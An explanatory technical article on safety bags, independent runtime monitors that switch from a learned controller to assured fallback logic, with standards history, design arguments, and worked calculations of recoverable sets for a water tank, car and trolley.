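# Safety bags that monitor what a learned controller does to a system

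## What a safety bag is and what it can watch

A safety bag is an independent monitor, built to its own specification, whose only task is to keep a system out of unsafe states. It works alongside the system's main controller and intervenes when the system nears one of those states. Engineers have used safety bags with ordinary software since at least the 1980s. They now also use them with learned controllers, whose behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error rather than explicit programming. Engineers cannot currently prove that a large neural network will always act correctly, but with a safety bag they can try to make the whole system safe without that proof.

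A safety bag can monitor a learned controller in two main ways. Output monitoring checks each command before it reaches the machinery. Effect monitoring lets the command run and then checks the measured condition of the system.

### The control loop

An automatic control system is a loop of four parts. Sensors measure the controlled system, which may be a chemical reactor, a vehicle or a tank of water. The controller turns the measurements into a command. Actuators such as valves, motors and brakes carry the command out, the system responds, and the sensors measure the response. A digital controller repeats this cycle at short intervals, numbered k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. One line describes what happens between one cycle and the next:

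x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k))

Here x is the current state of the system, described by physical or logical quantities such as level, speed or position. The command u is the controller's raw output, before the actuators and the system respond to it. The disturbance w is everything acting on the system that the controller does not set. The function f is the combined behaviour of the actuators and the system.

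Suppose a learned controller operates the inlet valve of a water tank. The state is the water level, the command u is the valve opening, and the disturbance is the water consumers draw from the outlet, along with any change in supply pressure. The controller might be a neural network trained in simulation, with a reward for steady supply at low pumping cost. The hazard is that the tank overflows. The controller can affect the level only through u, and the level also depends on how full the tank already was and how much water consumers draw.

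### Why a learned controller resists verification

Running such a network for a long time and counting the overflows can give enough confidence that it meets modest requirements. Butler and Finelli and, separately, Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that strict requirements would take impractically long to verify this way.

If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the failure probability is below p, a tester needs roughly n = ln(1/(1 − C))/p failure-free runs. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2009) lists figures that fit this formula. It is the Bureau of Indian Standards' reprint of the 2000 edition of IEC 61508 part 7, the catalogue of techniques in the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety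 systems. Showing a failure rate below one in a hundred at 95% confidence takes 300 runs, and showing a rate below one in 100,000 at 99.9% confidence takes 690,000.

Aviation requires far greater reliability. Catastrophic failures must be so rare that none is expected in the operating life of all aircraft of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, translate this into about one failure in a billion hours. By their rule of thumb, after n hours without a failure, and with no other information, the odds of another n hours without one are about even. Evidence for a billion failure-free hours therefore takes about a billion hours of testing, or some 115,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need more than a century. The tests must also be a random sample of real operating conditions, and there must be a reliable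 way to judge whether each test passed.

Aircraft still earn certification because engineers don't rely on testing alone. They also examine the software's design and construction until they have good reason to think it has few or no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby show that if this examination justifies 95% confidence that the system is free of faults, n hours of failure-free testing support a prediction of about 10n more hours without failure. Ten thousand hours of testing might then cover a small fleet's first year, and operators can extend the prediction each year as they gain experience.

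This examination breaks down for a learned controller, because its developers arrive at its behaviour by experiment over a limited set of examples, and the resulting network is too opaque for the detailed understanding that classical assurance requires. Often there is also no written specification to check it against. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) list the lack of a well-defined specification as the first difficulty, since examples have replaced written requirements. They discuss networks that interpret sensor signals, but the point also applies to networks that issue commands. Mathematical proof would avoid the limits of testing, but Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, call formal verification "not a practical reality" for networks with large numbers of parameters. Some researchers hope to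 build AI with safety guarantees from the start, but Bloomfield and Rushby regard those proposals as speculative. A controller that keeps learning in service is even harder to assure, because predictions from past operation assume that the future will resemble the past, and each round of learning puts that in doubt.

A safety bag is a simple monitor used in runtime assurance, which means securing safety through checks and interventions during operation as well as verification beforehand. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes the main idea as surrounding the untrusted component with simple monitors and controllers that detect and mitigate its hazardous behaviour.

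### Safe, not necessarily correct

The 2000 edition of IEC 61508-7 defines the safety bag in entry C.3.4. The bag is meant to protect against specification and implementation faults that remain in the software and affect safety. It is an external monitor on an independent computer, built to a different specification from the main computer's, and it is "solely concerned with ensuring that the main computer performs safe, not necessarily correct, actions". It monitors the main computer continuously and prevents the system from entering an unsafe state. If the main computer still heads into a potentially hazardous state, either the bag or the main computer has to bring the system back to a safe one. The bag's hardware and software should meet the appropriate safety integrity level, the standard's grade for how dependable a safety function has to be.

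A safety bag's separate specification matters as much as its separate computer. In software diversity, the next entry in the catalogue, several teams write programs to one specification and the system compares their answers. This can catch one team's mistake, but it doesn't help if the teams misread the specification in the same way. A safety bag follows its own specification, which covers a different and much smaller question, instead of comparing answers to the same one.

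For the tank, that question concerns a set S of safe states, such as all levels that leave a margin below the rim. The bag must keep x(k) in S at every step. To operate correctly, the controller must also meet demand, save energy, limit wear on the valve and refill the tank before the morning peak. A network that leaves the tank half empty on a hot afternoon performs badly but is safe from overflow. Another network could have the best supply record on the site and still flood the pump house one night. The bag needs a limit on the level and a way to enforce it, but it does not have to contain the right valve opening for any situation.

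A safety bag has a smaller task than the controller, so its program can be smaller and engineers can examine it with classical methods. Bloomfield and Rushby describe it as general practice in critical systems to separate the parts that deal with hazards from the parts that deliver the general functions, so that as little as possible needs the highest level of assurance. The safety bag still has to be verified, but it is simple enough to make that feasible.

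Somebody still has to work out S. Ferreira and colleagues give an example from Machin and colleagues, who turn a plain-language hazard analysis into a condition on measurable quantities. The requirement "The robot platform must not collide with a human" becomes a comparison between the robot's braking distance and the distance to the nearest obstacle that its laser detects. S is easier to work out for the tank, because the hazard and the measurement are practically the same thing.

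Safety bags have gone by several names. The second edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) replaced the text of 2000, and seems to have changed "safety bag" to "diverse monitor". The University of Edinburgh's *iec 61508 techniques*, a set of lecture slides, has "diverse monitor" where the older catalogue has "safety bag". *Diverse Monitor Techniques in Functional Safety*, a guide by the consultancy Risknowlogy, cites clause C.3.4 of the 2010 standard for the same term. The guide allows the monitor to share a computer with the controller if the two have separate memory, clocks and development tools, which is looser than the 2000 definition's requirement of an independent computer. Ferreira and colleagues also list "safety kernel", "safety manager" and "emergency layer" among the names in use.

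Early work on the technique used AI in the monitor. The only reference under the 2000 entry is a conference paper on using AI techniques to improve software safety. Nejdl, Neuhold and Theuretzbacher (1987), in *Using Artificial Intelligence Technology in Failsafe Realtime Systems*, specified a safety module of this kind for Elektra, an electronic railway interlocking. They built it as a production system, a form of AI program that consists of if-then rules, and planned a prototype with some 100 to 200 safety assertions. With a learned controller, the roles are reversed, and the monitor guards against the AI. This reversal makes sense because "AI" covers very different technologies. An engineer can read a rule base line by line and dispute any rule in it, but nobody can do that with the weights of a large neural network.

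### Four places to watch

In the 2000 definition, the bag monitors "the main computer" and protects "the system", but the definition does not specify what the bag should measure. On the tank, it could measure any of four things: the controller's inputs, its internals, its commands, or the resulting water level.

An input monitor checks the data going into the network. It can reject a level reading higher than the tank, or raise an alarm when the pattern of recent readings drifts too far from the pattern in the training data. Networks tend to be least reliable in conditions absent from their training data, but Ferreira and colleagues warn against relying on this tendency, because a network can handle unfamiliar data safely and still fail on familiar data. For example, a network may respond well to a burst main that produces readings unlike any in the training set, yet open the valve too far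 when the readings are ordinary.

A monitor can also watch the network's internals. One technique in the *White Paper* records which patterns of neuron activation occur during training and treats an unknown pattern in operation as a possible sign of error. This requires access to the inside of the network, which a supplier may not give. The recorded patterns also apply to only one set of weights, so retraining the network would mean collecting them again. For the tank, an unusual activation pattern carries no direct information about whether water is about to run over the rim.

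Output monitoring checks the valve command before the valve moves. In Risknowlogy's worked example, a controller for a chemical dosing pump, the monitor forces the pump off if the requested flow exceeds an absolute maximum or rises faster than a set limit. Fixed limits suit a pump that should never exceed a certain flow. They suit the tank less well, because a fully open valve is harmless when the tank is nearly empty but dangerous when it is nearly full. To judge the command u(k) properly, the monitor needs the current state x(k), a model of f that predicts the next level, and an assumption about the disturbance w(k).

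Effect monitoring uses a measurement instead of the prediction. The monitor waits for x(k+1) and compares the level with a limit. That level already reflects what the valve and the consumers did, so the monitor doesn't need access to the command. It can also catch more faults. If the valve sticks open, a command to close it will pass every test on commands while the tank keeps filling. The level gauge registers the rise whether the cause is the network, the valve or the supply. The 2000 catalogue contains similar advice under another heading, defensive programming, which says that software should check the effect of its output variables, "preferably by direct observation of associated system state changes".

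Effect monitoring requires a trustworthy measurement and can detect a change only after the change has happened. A simple gauge can measure the water level in a tank, but a car that must keep clear of pedestrians may depend on a second neural network to find them in camera images. Ferreira and colleagues note that traditional monitors often take the reliability of such estimates for granted. The delay also matters, because the water is already in the tank by the time the gauge shows a high level. Effect monitoring therefore suits systems whose state changes slowly enough to leave time for a response, which Winther and Fredriksen say is true in many cases.

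In the proposed arrangement, the monitor sits upstream of the learned controller, on the sensor side. In every cycle of reading sensors and commanding actuators, it selects either the learned controller or a fallback controller to run the next cycle. The fallback is simpler and already assured, and it takes over when the monitor intervenes. Where an AI system is an upgrade to an existing plant, the old control logic can serve as the fallback. On the tank, it might be a rule that closes the valve above a set level and reopens it once the level has dropped. Below the monitor's limit, the network can fill the tank with whatever pattern of valve openings it has learned.

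## The design argument for monitoring effects

Winther and Fredriksen, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, presented this arrangement at a safety and reliability conference in Stavanger in June 2025. A company installs a learned controller because it may run the plant better than the old software does. Restricting the controller for safety reduces that benefit, so Winther and Fredriksen looked for a method that restricts it as little as possible.

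### From a black box to a measured state

Winther and Fredriksen treat the controller as a black box, assuming nothing about its inner workings. Engineers who want to assure the AI itself can't do this, and Winther and Fredriksen argue that each of the engineers' three obvious options limits what the AI can do. First, they can restrict themselves to AI techniques that existing methods can assure, which makes machine learning difficult to use at all. Second, they can control how the network develops during training, but then they must write down every rule it has to obey. Since they can never be sure the list is complete, they will probably choose conservative rules that keep the network from learning as well as it could. Third, they can leave the network alone and check its commands during operation.

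Checking commands leaves the most freedom of the three approaches and has well-developed theory behind it. But "the smartness of the AI is limited by the monitor" (Winther and Fredriksen), because the monitor discards every command it doesn't recognise as acceptable, even one better than anything a conventional controller would have issued.

Suppose the water tank's network has learned that demand jumps at six every morning. At ten to six, with the tank 90% full, it opens the valve wide. The output monitor blocks the command because an engineer who never thought about the morning peak wrote a rule that forbids a wide opening above 85%. Without the rule, the level would have climbed to 93% and then dropped when demand rose. An output monitor with a good demand forecast would have allowed the command, but its designers would have had to build in much of what the network had learned.

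An effect monitor with its switching boundary at 95% would not have intervened that morning. In a system that changes as slowly as the tank, the monitor can wait until the last moment when the fallback controller can still keep the system safe. Winther and Fredriksen conclude that monitoring the state gives the AI the most freedom.

### Choosing the controller for each cycle

One rule describes how the monitor chooses between the two controllers in each cycle:

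u(k) = c_AI(x(k)) if x(k) is in B, and u(k) = c_old(x(k)) otherwise

Here c_AI is the learned controller, c_old is the existing control logic, and B is the set of states inside the switching boundary. The monitor needs only a measurement of x(k) and a definition of B.

Winther and Fredriksen's design combines a safety bag with an architecture from Bloomfield and Rushby. In that architecture, unassured AI interprets the sensor data and chooses the actions, and a separate backup, built and assured by conventional methods, can override the AI. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can detect whether the aircraft is inside the block, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back.

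Winther and Fredriksen work through two scenarios, both upgrades of existing plants with the old control logic as the fallback. The safety bag's role depends on whether the plant also has a separate safety system.

### Upgrading a plant that has its own safety system

In the first scenario, the plant has a control system and an independent safety function that engineers have already assured. In a nuclear power plant, for example, the control system runs the reactor from day to day, and a separate trip system shuts it down if something goes wrong. The old control system also performs fairly well and doesn't trigger the safety function more often than the operators can accept.

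The upgrade adds the AI and the monitor to the control side and doesn't change the safety function. To argue that the plant is still safe, its engineers have to show that the new parts can't interfere with the safety function. They made the same case for the old controller, so Winther and Fredriksen see no reason why doing so again should be a serious problem. The owner has to develop the monitor and document that the new parts are independent of the safety function.

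The bag's purpose here is to improve reliability by returning control to the old logic before the network's behaviour triggers a shutdown. On the tank, the safety function might be a float switch that cuts off the supply at 98%, and the bag would return control at 95%.

Safety still depends on the bag indirectly, because the accident rate is roughly the number of demands on the safety function per year multiplied by the probability that it fails on a demand. Suppose the old controller triggers the float switch once in ten years, and the switch fails once in 1,000 demands. The tank then overflows about once in 10,000 years. If a badly behaved network triggered the switch every month, the tank would overflow about once in 83 years, even with the same switch. A bag that caught 99 out of 100 of these excursions would reduce this to about once in 8,300 years, if the bag and the switch don't fail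 for the same reason, such as a fault in a shared level gauge.

Engineers can realistically demonstrate a 99% success rate. According to the figures in the IEC catalogue, 300 trials without a failure support that rate at 95% confidence, if the trials are a fair sample of the excursions the network will cause.

### Upgrading a plant that relies on its control logic for safety

The second scenario has no independent safety function, and the old control logic handles safety along with everything else. After the upgrade, the monitor and the old logic have to provide both safety and reliability between them. Winther and Fredriksen set out three claims that the plant's engineers must support with evidence:

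1. The monitor can detect that the system has left its defined bounds, and can transfer control to the old logic before the system enters an unsafe state.
2. The old logic can avoid the unsafe state once it has control.
3. Neither the AI nor the monitor can cause the old logic to fail in keeping the system safe.

Winther and Fredriksen credit the claims to Winther's 2006 paper, *Fault tolerance to facilitate the use of artificial intelligence in critical systems*. He wrote it for that year's European Safety and Reliability Conference in Estoril, Portugal, whose proceedings were published as *Safety and Reliability for Managing Risk*. They describe the approach as similar to the runtime assurance architectures that the standards organisation ASTM defined for aircraft in 2021, but aimed specifically at AI. The claims are older than today's deep neural networks, but they still apply because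 none of them depends on how the AI works.

The first claim holds only if the bounds leave enough time for the monitor to detect the problem and for the old logic to act. According to Winther and Fredriksen, the key question for the whole scenario is how fast the system can change state.

Years of service may do little to support the second claim, because the old logic now has a different job. It used to run the plant continuously, but now it takes over only when the system is already close to danger. Winther and Fredriksen say that engineers must show it remains safe when used this way. Its service record comes from states that the old logic itself produced. For example, a controller that always kept the tank about half full has never had to take over at 95% with the valve wide open. Engineers can support the first two claims with control barrier functions, a mathematical tool that limits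 how quickly a system may approach the edge of its safe set.

The third claim is that the AI will not interfere with the old logic, for example by using up processor time that the logic needs or overwriting part of its memory. Winther and Fredriksen regard this problem as well known, though not trivial, because engineers regularly have to exclude such faults when they prove the integrity of safety functions.

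If any of the three claims is false, the second scenario has no further safeguard, but designers can add one. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) analyses the hazards of a neural network that flies a wingman aircraft. One of its requirements applies when the runtime assurance system fails to correct a bad command. The system must then inform the human pilot, and control switches to the pilot automatically.

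Winther and Fredriksen prefer the first scenario, but they consider the second viable in many situations.

### Retraining and learning in service

A controller that learns in service is harder to assure, but Winther and Fredriksen argue that with a safety bag it doesn't really matter whether the AI continues to change. The three claims concern the monitor, the old logic and the physical system, none of which change when the network's weights do.

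This holds only if the evidence for the first claim covers every command that the actuators can carry out. Suppose the tank's engineers set the switching boundary from the fastest rise in level during the network's first year. A retrained network might fill the tank faster, and the boundary would then be too high. If they instead calculate the boundary for a fully open valve, full supply pressure and no consumption, retraining cannot invalidate it. The evidence for the third claim must also cover the learning process, which uses additional processor time and memory.

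Learning changes how often the monitor intervenes. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a controller learned to steer a drifting vehicle while a safety filter corrected the curvature of its planned path. Early in training, the filter made heavy corrections, but the vehicle still strayed so far from its path that the runs ended early. Later, the controller's plans were smoother and the filter had less to correct.

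Interventions don't always become rarer. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) cites earlier findings that a controller may repeatedly attempt unsafe actions if its training didn't account for the filter. A controller can also come to rely on its monitor. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trained controllers to choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one. They learned strategies with long waits only with a runtime monitor in place. In a pendulum-balancing task with a fixed waiting time, the monitor intervened on 80.6% of steps, and the system ended up behaving like a standard textbook controller.

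Designers can reduce interventions by including the monitor in training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment, so the controller learns to avoid the consequences of being overridden. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) adds a training penalty that grows with the difference between the action the controller proposed and the action the filter allowed. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that a controller trained behind a filter can still reach the best performance that the safety constraints permit.

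The filters in these studies mostly correct commands rather than switch controllers based on the state. The lesson probably applies to switching too, since a controller can learn to avoid either kind of intervention only if it experiences that kind in training. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) treats the two as variants of one design, in which a monitor computes a safety margin from the state and, optionally, the intended action.

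### What late intervention costs

The more freedom effect monitoring gives the AI, the smaller the safety margin. On the tank, the gap between the switching boundary at 95% and the rim has to allow for gauge errors and for any water that arrives while the monitor reacts and the valve closes. Raising the boundary gives the AI more room but leaves less margin for mistakes in these estimates, while lowering it causes more interventions.

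Setting the boundary slightly too high leads to an unnecessary shutdown in the first scenario, because the float switch still works, but to a flood in the second. The argument for waiting until the last moment is therefore strongest where the bag isn't responsible for safety.

Frequent interventions have drawbacks. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that conventional guards may act too often, partly because of false alarms, and too crudely, as when a car brakes hard for an obstacle it could have steered around. They also point out that the main controller has to take the guard into account. A self-driving car might correctly calculate that a manoeuvre is safe and still have to choose a worse one, because the first would set off the emergency brakes. The guard can therefore limit the AI without ever intervening. The hazard analysis of the wingman aircraft accordingly includes a requirement that the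 runtime assurance system activate only when necessary.

Bloomfield and Rushby explain that many nuclear plants have a limitation system, between the control system and the shutdown system, that keeps the reactor within safe limits while it continues to operate. The main burden of proof for safety rests on the shutdown system, but the limitation system is still worth having because emergency shutdowns are disruptive and expensive, and it almost certainly makes them rarer. The safety bag in the first scenario does much the same job.

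Winther and Fredriksen accept that unexpected behaviour by the AI will trigger safety functions and make the plant less reliable, but they argue that a reliability problem is clearly preferable to a safety problem because it usually requires much less rigorous assurance. The tank figures support this for the first scenario, where a bag that works 99% of the time is good enough. The argument is weaker for the second, where the same bag has to prevent accidents and needs the full rigour of a safety function. An unnecessary intervention does little harm there, since the plant runs on its old logic for a while. In other systems, the intervention can itself be dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the checks and corrective actions add complexity and may introduce new hazards.

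### "Safe AI" and "safe use of AI"

Winther and Fredriksen call assuring the model itself "safe AI" and building a safe system around it "safe use of AI". The second includes the first, since a designer can build the system with an AI that engineers have shown to be safe. Winther and Fredriksen recommend starting with the architecture and minimizing the need to trust the AI.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, took up the distinction within months and firmly supported the same side. They consider it intrinsically difficult to make AI trustworthy and say that attempts to do so typically provide "little credible assurance". They want regulators to encourage or require external monitoring and fail-safe mechanisms, particularly in high-risk applications. They support external checks in general and don't single out the monitoring of effects.

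Bloomfield and Rushby also observe that developers increasingly favour "safe AI" as AI takes over more of a system. A self-driving car contains plenty of conventional engineering where a guard can be built. A product built around a large language model may be little more than a wrapper, so people expect the protections to be inside the model. They think such products still need external checks, although the checks will probably have to use AI too.

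Other researchers instead try to assure the model itself through careful training, internal safeguards and systematic examination. Winther and Fredriksen describe one such method, AMLAS, which has six stages and produces a structured safety argument for a machine learning component while developers build it. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a more direct method for an aviation application in which a neural network compresses a large table of data. The developers find the inputs for which the network gives a wrong answer and store them in a small lookup table, which corrects the network. This makes even a poor network safe, but a poor network needs a larger lookup table.

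This works because the original table contains the right answer for every input. A controller that learned by trial and error has no such table. Nobody has a list of correct valve openings for every combination of water level and demand, and such a list would make the network largely unnecessary.

The better argument for "safe AI" is that some systems can't do without it. Winther and Fredriksen use a car to show how much a designer can leave to conventional technology. AI can run the adaptive cruise control and the blind-spot warnings, because neither is critical as long as something else prevents collisions. They propose radar or lidar with simple rules for collision avoidance, and a detectable cable buried in the road for lane keeping. The cable would have to be in every road the car uses. Simple collision avoidance also has limits. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association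 tests in which the emergency braking systems then on sale helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections.

Better detection would probably require AI in the guard. Bloomfield and Rushby say they are torn between simple guards that engineers can assure but drivers may not tolerate, and more capable guards that nobody can yet assure. They conclude that such systems need both approaches. Winther and Fredriksen concede that AI is sometimes the only realistic option, as in autonomous driving. They write that "we are stuck" if designers use AI for a safety function there and can't assure it.

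## When a state monitor can intervene in time

A safety bag that monitors effects must intervene early enough to allow for its own delay and the fallback controller's. Engineers can calculate how early that is from the physics of the plant and the limits of its actuators.

### Three nested sets of states

Here the tank's safe set S includes every level up to the rim, and the margins are calculated separately.

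The recoverable set R contains the states from which the fallback controller can keep the system in S indefinitely under any disturbances within the assumed limits. Some safe states lie outside R. If the water is 1 cm below the rim and the valve is wide open, the tank hasn't overflowed yet, but an overflow may be unavoidable because water keeps flowing in while the valve closes. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) explains that the recoverable set accounts for the physical system's inertia and so gives the fallback enough time to act.

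The set B inside the switching boundary has to be smaller than R, because the system keeps moving between the moment it crosses the boundary and the moment the fallback takes over. The sets therefore nest:

B ⊂ R ⊂ S

### The timing condition

Suppose the monitor measures the state every T seconds and needs up to d seconds to switch controllers. At time t, it measures a state just inside B and leaves the learned controller in control. If the state leaves B a moment later, the monitor can't detect this before t + T, and the fallback's first command may not take effect until t + T + d. Until then, the system responds to whatever the learned controller commands.

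Let U be the set of all commands that the actuators can carry out, and W the set of all disturbances that the engineers consider possible. Reach(x, U, W, τ) is then the set of all states that the system can pass through within τ seconds of leaving x, under any sequence of commands from U and disturbances from W. The monitor can intervene in time if

Reach(x, U, W, T + d) ⊆ R for every x in B.

This is enough to keep a system that starts in B from ever leaving S, provided the monitor returns control only when the state is back in B. If the state is in B at one measurement, then at the next it is either still in B, and the same argument applies again, or outside B, and the monitor switches to the fallback. The state is still in R when the fallback takes over, so by the definition of R the fallback keeps it in S.

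*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) proves a theorem of this kind for a robot programming framework. The monitor runs every Δ seconds, and the safe controller runs at least that often. The safe controller must be able to keep the robot within a given set of states indefinitely, so this set corresponds to R. The monitor switches to the safe controller as soon as some sequence of commands could take the robot out of the set within 2Δ seconds. That covers a wait of up to Δ for the next check and up to Δ more for the safe controller to run.

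The theorem treats the main controller as a black box and assumes only that its commands belong to a known set, U. On the tank, the valve enforces this assumption, since a command to open it to 300% opens it fully. Desai and colleagues point out that analysing the controller's actual behaviour would give a more precise result, but the controller would then no longer be a black box. Their framework belongs to the Simplex family of designs. Later variants of Simplex, such as the one in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022), narrow U to the one command that the controller has just proposed.

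### The tank in numbers

Suppose the tank has a floor area of 2 m² and overflows at 4.00 m. The inlet delivers at most 0.05 m³/s, so the level rises at most 0.05/2 = 0.025 m/s, when the valve is fully open and nobody draws water. The monitor measures the level once a second and needs up to another second to switch. The fallback then closes the valve at a steady rate, which takes 10 s from fully open. The inflow falls evenly to zero during that time, averaging half its maximum. The gauge can be wrong by up to 0.05 m in either direction.

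| Step | Margin | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Overflow, the edge of S | – | 4.00 m |
| Rise while the valve closes: 0.025 × 10 / 2 | 0.125 m | 3.875 m, the edge of R |
| Rise during measuring and switching: 0.025 × 2 | 0.05 m | 3.825 m, the edge of B |
| Gauge error | 0.05 m | 3.775 m, the reading at which the monitor switches |

The second margin is an example of a technique that *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes as common. The technique shrinks the recoverable region by the fastest possible rate of change multiplied by the length of a time step.

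A boundary at 95% of the tank's height, or 3.80 m, would be 2.5 cm too high. In the worst case, about 50 litres would run over the rim.

The edge of R at 3.875 m assumes that the valve is fully open when the fallback takes over. A monitor that also measures the valve's position can use a larger recoverable set. If the valve is open by a fraction v, and the inflow is proportional to v, closing it takes 10v seconds and the level rises by 0.125v² metres. R then consists of all combinations of level h and opening v for which

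h + 0.125v² ≤ 4.00.

If the valve opens no faster than it closes, a closed valve can reach only a fifth of its full opening in the 2 s before the fallback takes over. The level would rise 0.5 cm in those 2 s and another 0.5 cm as the valve closed. The monitor could therefore allow a reading of up to 3.94 m while the valve is shut. The second measurement lets the network use another 16.5 cm of the tank, but the safety bag then also depends on the sensor that provides it.

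### Why a car is harder

A car travelling at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h, covers 10 m during a reaction time of 0.5 s. Braking at 6 m/s² takes another 20²/(2 × 6) = 33 m, so the monitor has to intervene about 43 m before a stationary obstacle. That figure assumes the car holds its speed until the brakes engage. If the learned controller accelerates at 3 m/s² during the half second, the car reaches 21.5 m/s and needs about 49 m. The boundary has to be at the larger distance to cover every possible command.

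The tank loses 22.5 cm of usable height, less than 6%, and takes at least 160 s to fill from empty. The car needs a long stretch of clear road, and its sensors have to cover all of it. Its braking distance grows with the square of its speed. At 30 m/s, it needs 90 m to stop even if it doesn't accelerate first.

Other road users can also enter that stretch. A pedestrian who steps out 20 m ahead puts the car outside R at once, without the car having approached the boundary. In the timing condition, this is a disturbance that moves the state a long way in an instant. The guarantee covers it only if the engineers include it in W, which shrinks B to the states in which the car is driving slowly enough to stop within 20 m.

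In *RADICS*, Wheatman, Chen and colleagues (2021) put a similar limit on their monitoring architecture for AI controllers. It requires that no single decision can cause total system failure, because otherwise the safe algorithm would always have to be in control. They expect this to rule out some applications, such as self-driving cars, but say the architecture still suits many systems that enter bad states gradually.

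### Calculating the recoverable set with an ellipsoid

Simple arithmetic is enough for the tank, but a system with several interacting quantities needs a more general method. One of the best known comes from the Simplex architecture. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) describes the architecture as a technology for introducing new control software safely while the plant keeps running, and demonstrates it on plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, a standard process in semiconductor manufacturing.

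Lui Sha's 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" describes an architecture that switches between a high-assurance and a high-performance controller, according to Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation, which Sha supervised. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this architecture to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

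Simplex represents the recoverable set as an ellipsoid, the equivalent of an ellipse in any number of dimensions. Let x be the system's deviation from its target state, and suppose that under the fallback controller it changes at the rate dx/dt = Ax, where A is a matrix that describes the plant and the fallback together. Engineers look for a symmetric matrix P that makes x'Px positive for every x other than zero and satisfies

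A'P + PA = −Q,

where Q is another matrix of the same kind and the prime marks a transposed vector or matrix. The number V(x) = x'Px acts as a measure of energy, called a Lyapunov function. Its rate of change under the fallback is

dV/dt = x'(A'P + PA)x = −x'Qx,

which is negative everywhere except at the target. V therefore keeps falling while the fallback is in control, and a state with x'Px ≤ 1 can never get out of that region. Engineers scale P so that the region fits inside S and the fallback never needs more force there than the actuators can deliver. If disturbances act on the system, V must also fall at the edge of the region for the worst of them.

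Take a trolley on a track that ends 1 m to either side of the centre. Its fallback controller accelerates it by −p − s, where p is its position in metres and s its speed in metres per second. With Q as the identity matrix, and P scaled to fit the track, the method gives

1.2p² + 0.8ps + 0.8s² ≤ 1.

A trolley half a metre right of centre and moving left at 0.8 m/s scores 0.49 and is recoverable. If it moves right at the same speed, it scores 1.13 and lies outside the ellipsoid. A limit on position alone would not distinguish the two cases.

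The ellipsoid is conservative, however. If the fallback takes over in the second case, the trolley gets no further than 0.78 m from the centre before it turns back, so the state was recoverable. But no ellipse based on this P can include that state and still fit between the ends of the track. Every approximation of R has to err on the small side, because an overestimate can cause an accident.

### Calculating it by following the system's motion

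Reachability analysis follows the system's possible movements directly and can find recoverable sets of any shape. In its backward form, engineers start with the whole safe set and remove every state from which the fallback could fail. In discrete steps,

R₀ = S, and Rᵢ₊₁ = {x in Rᵢ : f(x, c_old(x), w) is in Rᵢ for every w in W}.

The first pass removes the states that could become unsafe in one step, the second removes those that could become unsafe in two, and so on. If a pass removes nothing, the remaining states are the largest recoverable set for that fallback. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) lists backward reachability as one of the methods that address how conservative the original ellipsoid is. The drawback is the amount of calculation, since a grid with 100 points for each quantity has 10,000 points for two quantities and a trillion for six.

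*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) uses both approaches for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. The method first calculates a small ellipsoid around the path in which the fallback is sure to stabilise the robot. It then divides the remaining states, described by sideways error and heading error, into cells. For each cell, a program calculates a tube that encloses every course the robot could take under the fallback. If the tube stays within the 1 m limit and ends inside the ellipsoid within 3.5 s, the whole cell is recoverable. If not, the program splits the cell and tries again, up to ten times. The tubes must be slightly too wide to guarantee that they enclose every course, and the excess builds up over time, which is one reason for using small cells.

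This took about 100 minutes on a laptop for one version of the fallback, but engineers do it only once, before the robot goes into service. Jäger and colleagues also calculate a separate recoverable set for each range of path curvature, so that the robot doesn't have to keep to the limits of the sharpest bend when driving straight. During operation, the monitor looks up the sets that apply to the path ahead. In 81,749 decisions on the real robot, this took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, in a control cycle of 50 ms.

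### When the measurements are uncertain

The tank's monitor allows for gauge error by subtracting 5 cm. In other systems, the monitor also has to infer quantities that no sensor measures, such as a speed from a series of positions. An interval observer is a program that calculates guaranteed lower and upper limits on the true value of each quantity.

Suppose the state changes according to x(k+1) = Mx(k) + Gu(k) + w(k), and the sensors deliver y(k) = Cx(k) + n(k), where n is measurement noise and M, G and C are known matrices. The observer calculates its upper limit x̄ as

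x̄(k+1) = (M − LC)x̄(k) + Ly(k) + the highest possible value of Gu(k) + w(k) − Ln(k).

It calculates the lower limit in the same way from the lowest possible value. The designer chooses the matrix L, which sets how strongly the measurements correct the estimate. Subtracting the true state from the upper limit shows how the gap e = x̄ − x develops:

e(k+1) = (M − LC)e(k) + a term that is never negative.

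If L makes every entry of M − LC zero or positive, a gap that starts out positive never becomes negative, so the true state stays below the upper limit. The same reasoning applies to the lower limit. The designer also has to keep the interval from widening without end, because a limit that drifts to infinity is correct but useless.

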